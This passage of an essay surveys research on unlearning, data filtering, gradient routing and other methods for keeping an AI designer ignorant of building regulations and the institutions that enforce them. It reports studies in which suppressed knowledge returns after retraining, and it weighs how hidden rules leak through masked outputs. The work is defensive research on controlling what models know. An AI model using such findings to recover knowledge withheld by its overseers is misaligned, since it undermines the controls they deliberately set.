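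This view explains why the other two can both seem right. The mask passes on few facts about institutions, as the optimist expects. But a designer that already knows about institutions needs only a few clues to infer that they apply to its job. Builders would then need to control what the designer knows before it starts work.

### How quickly suppressed knowledge returns

Builders who start with an ordinary language model could try to remove its knowledge of regulations by unlearning. The evidence suggests that unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it.

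Deeb and Roger tested several unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and tried to remove them from the model. They then retrained it on 628 of those facts and tested it on 157 others. The model recovered at least 88% of its earlier accuracy on those 157. Retraining couldn't have taught it those facts, so most of them must have remained in its weights.

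This result is a problem for the view that only numbers leak. If a designer's knowledge of inspectors is suppressed rather than erased, a lesson about riser limits might bring some of it back, even though it doesn't mention inspectors. But masked stairs are a much weaker trigger than 628 removed facts in question-and-answer form, and researchers disagree about how strong the trigger has to be.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of a model's earlier performance. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), unrelated examples did not restore the unlearned knowledge, but a small number of related examples restored it fully. Training on related examples from biology also restored some knowledge of cybersecurity.

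The form of the text may matter more than its topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models recovered forgotten facts after training on text with the same sentence structure about different people or things, but not after training on text about the same people or things in a different format. If that holds for building rules, an error message written like a clause of a regulation could be riskier to train on than a long list of riser heights, even if the message concerned a different rule.

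Some unlearning appears to last longer. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers removed facts on five topics and then retrained the model on two of them. After 1,000 steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three topics. But tests like this can miss hidden knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that seemed robust when retrained only on permitted data but regained most of the forgotten content when the retraining data also included some of that content. The training algorithm mattered too. With stochastic gradient descent, one of the simplest algorithms, none of the models recovered anything, so that test couldn't distinguish a good unlearning method from a bad one.

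These studies used different models, methods and facts, so they don't establish how a designer's own masked work would affect it. Builders could test this by training an unlearned designer on masked stairs, asking it about inspectors and appeals, and comparing its answers with those of a copy trained on unrestricted stairs.

Long training on other material may turn suppression into real forgetting. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned an artificial grammar with several levels of rules and then trained on text without some of those rules. It soon stopped using the deleted rules, but for a while it could relearn most levels much faster than an untrained network could learn them. After much longer training, it had lost that advantage at nearly every level, along with its internal representations of the deleted rules. A designer that spends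 years on purely technical work might similarly lose what it once knew about institutions, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a modern language model.

### How long filtered ignorance lasts

Filtering keeps the knowledge out from the start, and its effects last much longer. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They used another language model to extract keywords from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the total. A multi-stage version of the filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

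The researchers then tried to undo the filtering with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge, although it quickly broke the other models' safeguards.

Masked stairs contain far less about building authorities than those 300 million tokens contained about biological threats. A designer whose training data had no regulations should therefore take a long time to learn about institutions. The comparison doesn't apply to the riser cap, a single number that the designer could infer from a few dozen choices. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that 300 million tokens isn't many in absolute terms.

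Shilov and colleagues compared filtering with unlearning on the same task. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep out biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They then trained each model on biology and measured how much of this training it needed to catch up with a model that had never been restricted.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
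|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues' own method | 92 million tokens |

The original collection contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The strictly filtered model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up, while the unlearned model needed less than a tenth.

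A filter has to catch passing mentions of the forbidden subject as well as whole documents about it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English pages. Engineering texts mention building codes in much the same way, so keeping them would let in fragments of the rules, but discarding them all would remove a lot of useful engineering.

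Rathi and Radford addressed this by filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Replacing medical tokens left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

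Making suppressed knowledge harder to restore can damage related knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi tried suppressing only individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. This did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology, but it also made the medical knowledge easier to restore. Similarly, suppressing everything related to building regulations might weaken the designer's knowledge of structures or fire.

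Filtering also can't stop a model from using what it reads during a job. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and gave the filtered models the relevant abstract with each one, and the models did well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, could prevent this. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both supplied the abstract and trained the model on the forbidden subject. A designer that reads the checker's error messages and later trains on its transcripts would get both kinds of exposure, though in much smaller amounts.

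### What the countermeasures cost

The simplest protection is to freeze the designer's weights before it starts work. It then can't learn anything permanent from masked outputs, and freezing uses no extra computation. The designer still reads its own history during a job, so the builders also have to manage its context. The main drawback is that a frozen designer can't improve. If clients dislike its landings, they'll have the same complaint next year unless engineers build a new version, and choosing that version brings back the slow selection that Kumar and Garrabrant describe.

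Engineers could make learning temporary by freezing the designer's weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter, for each building. The adapter would learn the client's preferences and perhaps the riser cap, and the engineers would delete it when the job ended. This is safer than unlearning because the original weights never change. But the designer would have to relearn general lessons, such as how to fit a stair into a narrow hall, for every building. Deleting the adapter also doesn't delete the stairs it helped produce, so the next version of the designer could still learn the cap if someone trained it on them.

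With periodic resets, the designer trains normally for a while before engineers restore an earlier copy. The right interval between resets depends on how strongly the designer would have chosen the forbidden option. If the indifferent designer gave a ban on 240 mm a 1% probability, eight masked risers would raise it to about 9%. The devoted designer, starting from the same 1%, would reach 25% after one masked riser. These figures assume a learner that draws ideal conclusions from the evidence, and in ordinary training the probability would usually rise more slowly. A short interval limits leakage but discards most of what the designer learned about its work.

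Engineers might prefer to erase the leaked rule and keep everything else. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning may be more reliable for facts learned in fine-tuning, as leaked rules are, than for facts from a model's original training. Restoring an old copy is still safer, since it doesn't require anyone to know what leaked.

Masked updates let the designer learn permanently without directly training it against forbidden options. To use them for fine-tuning, builders have to save the mask with every choice. This takes more storage and creates a detailed record of the rules, and builders must keep that record from the designer. Information about the rules can still reach the designer indirectly, through a value function or clients' preferences.

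Zabounidis and colleagues see another drawback, since a program trained this way will always need its mask. This hardly matters for a restricted designer, because its builders plan to keep the checker anyway. A bigger concern is that not knowing the rules may make the designer worse at its job. In Craftax, learning to predict which actions were valid raised the score of agents with the largest kind of network by 7%, even though they had the true mask either way. But it didn't raise the average score with the other two kinds, so the harm from not knowing the rules may be small or absent.

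Gradient routing is meant to confine unwanted knowledge to one part of a network by controlling which parts learn from each piece of data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general method. Shilov and colleagues' version, the last row of the table above, reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Articles labeled as biology update only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, the researchers switch the reserved part off, so the network learns to work without it. The remaining articles train the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero.

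The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labeling mistakes. In another test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled total. With data filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation in the Wikipedia experiment. The researchers tested it only on small models.

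A restricted designer's outputs are harder to label than articles, which are each mostly about biology or mostly about something else. A generator learns both good design and the hidden rule from every masked stair, so if builders labeled them all as forbidden material, they would delete the design lessons along with the rule.

Builders could instead divide the unmasked training loss, sending updates from its preference term, $-\log q(a)$, to the main network and updates from its rule term, $-\log \alpha$, to the reserved part. Until they delete the reserved part, the designer could follow many of the rules without a checker, which might be useful for trusted engineers. Afterwards, it should retain much less information about the rules. Nobody appears to have tried this. Builders who don't need a version that has learned the rules could get most of the benefit from an ordinary masked update.
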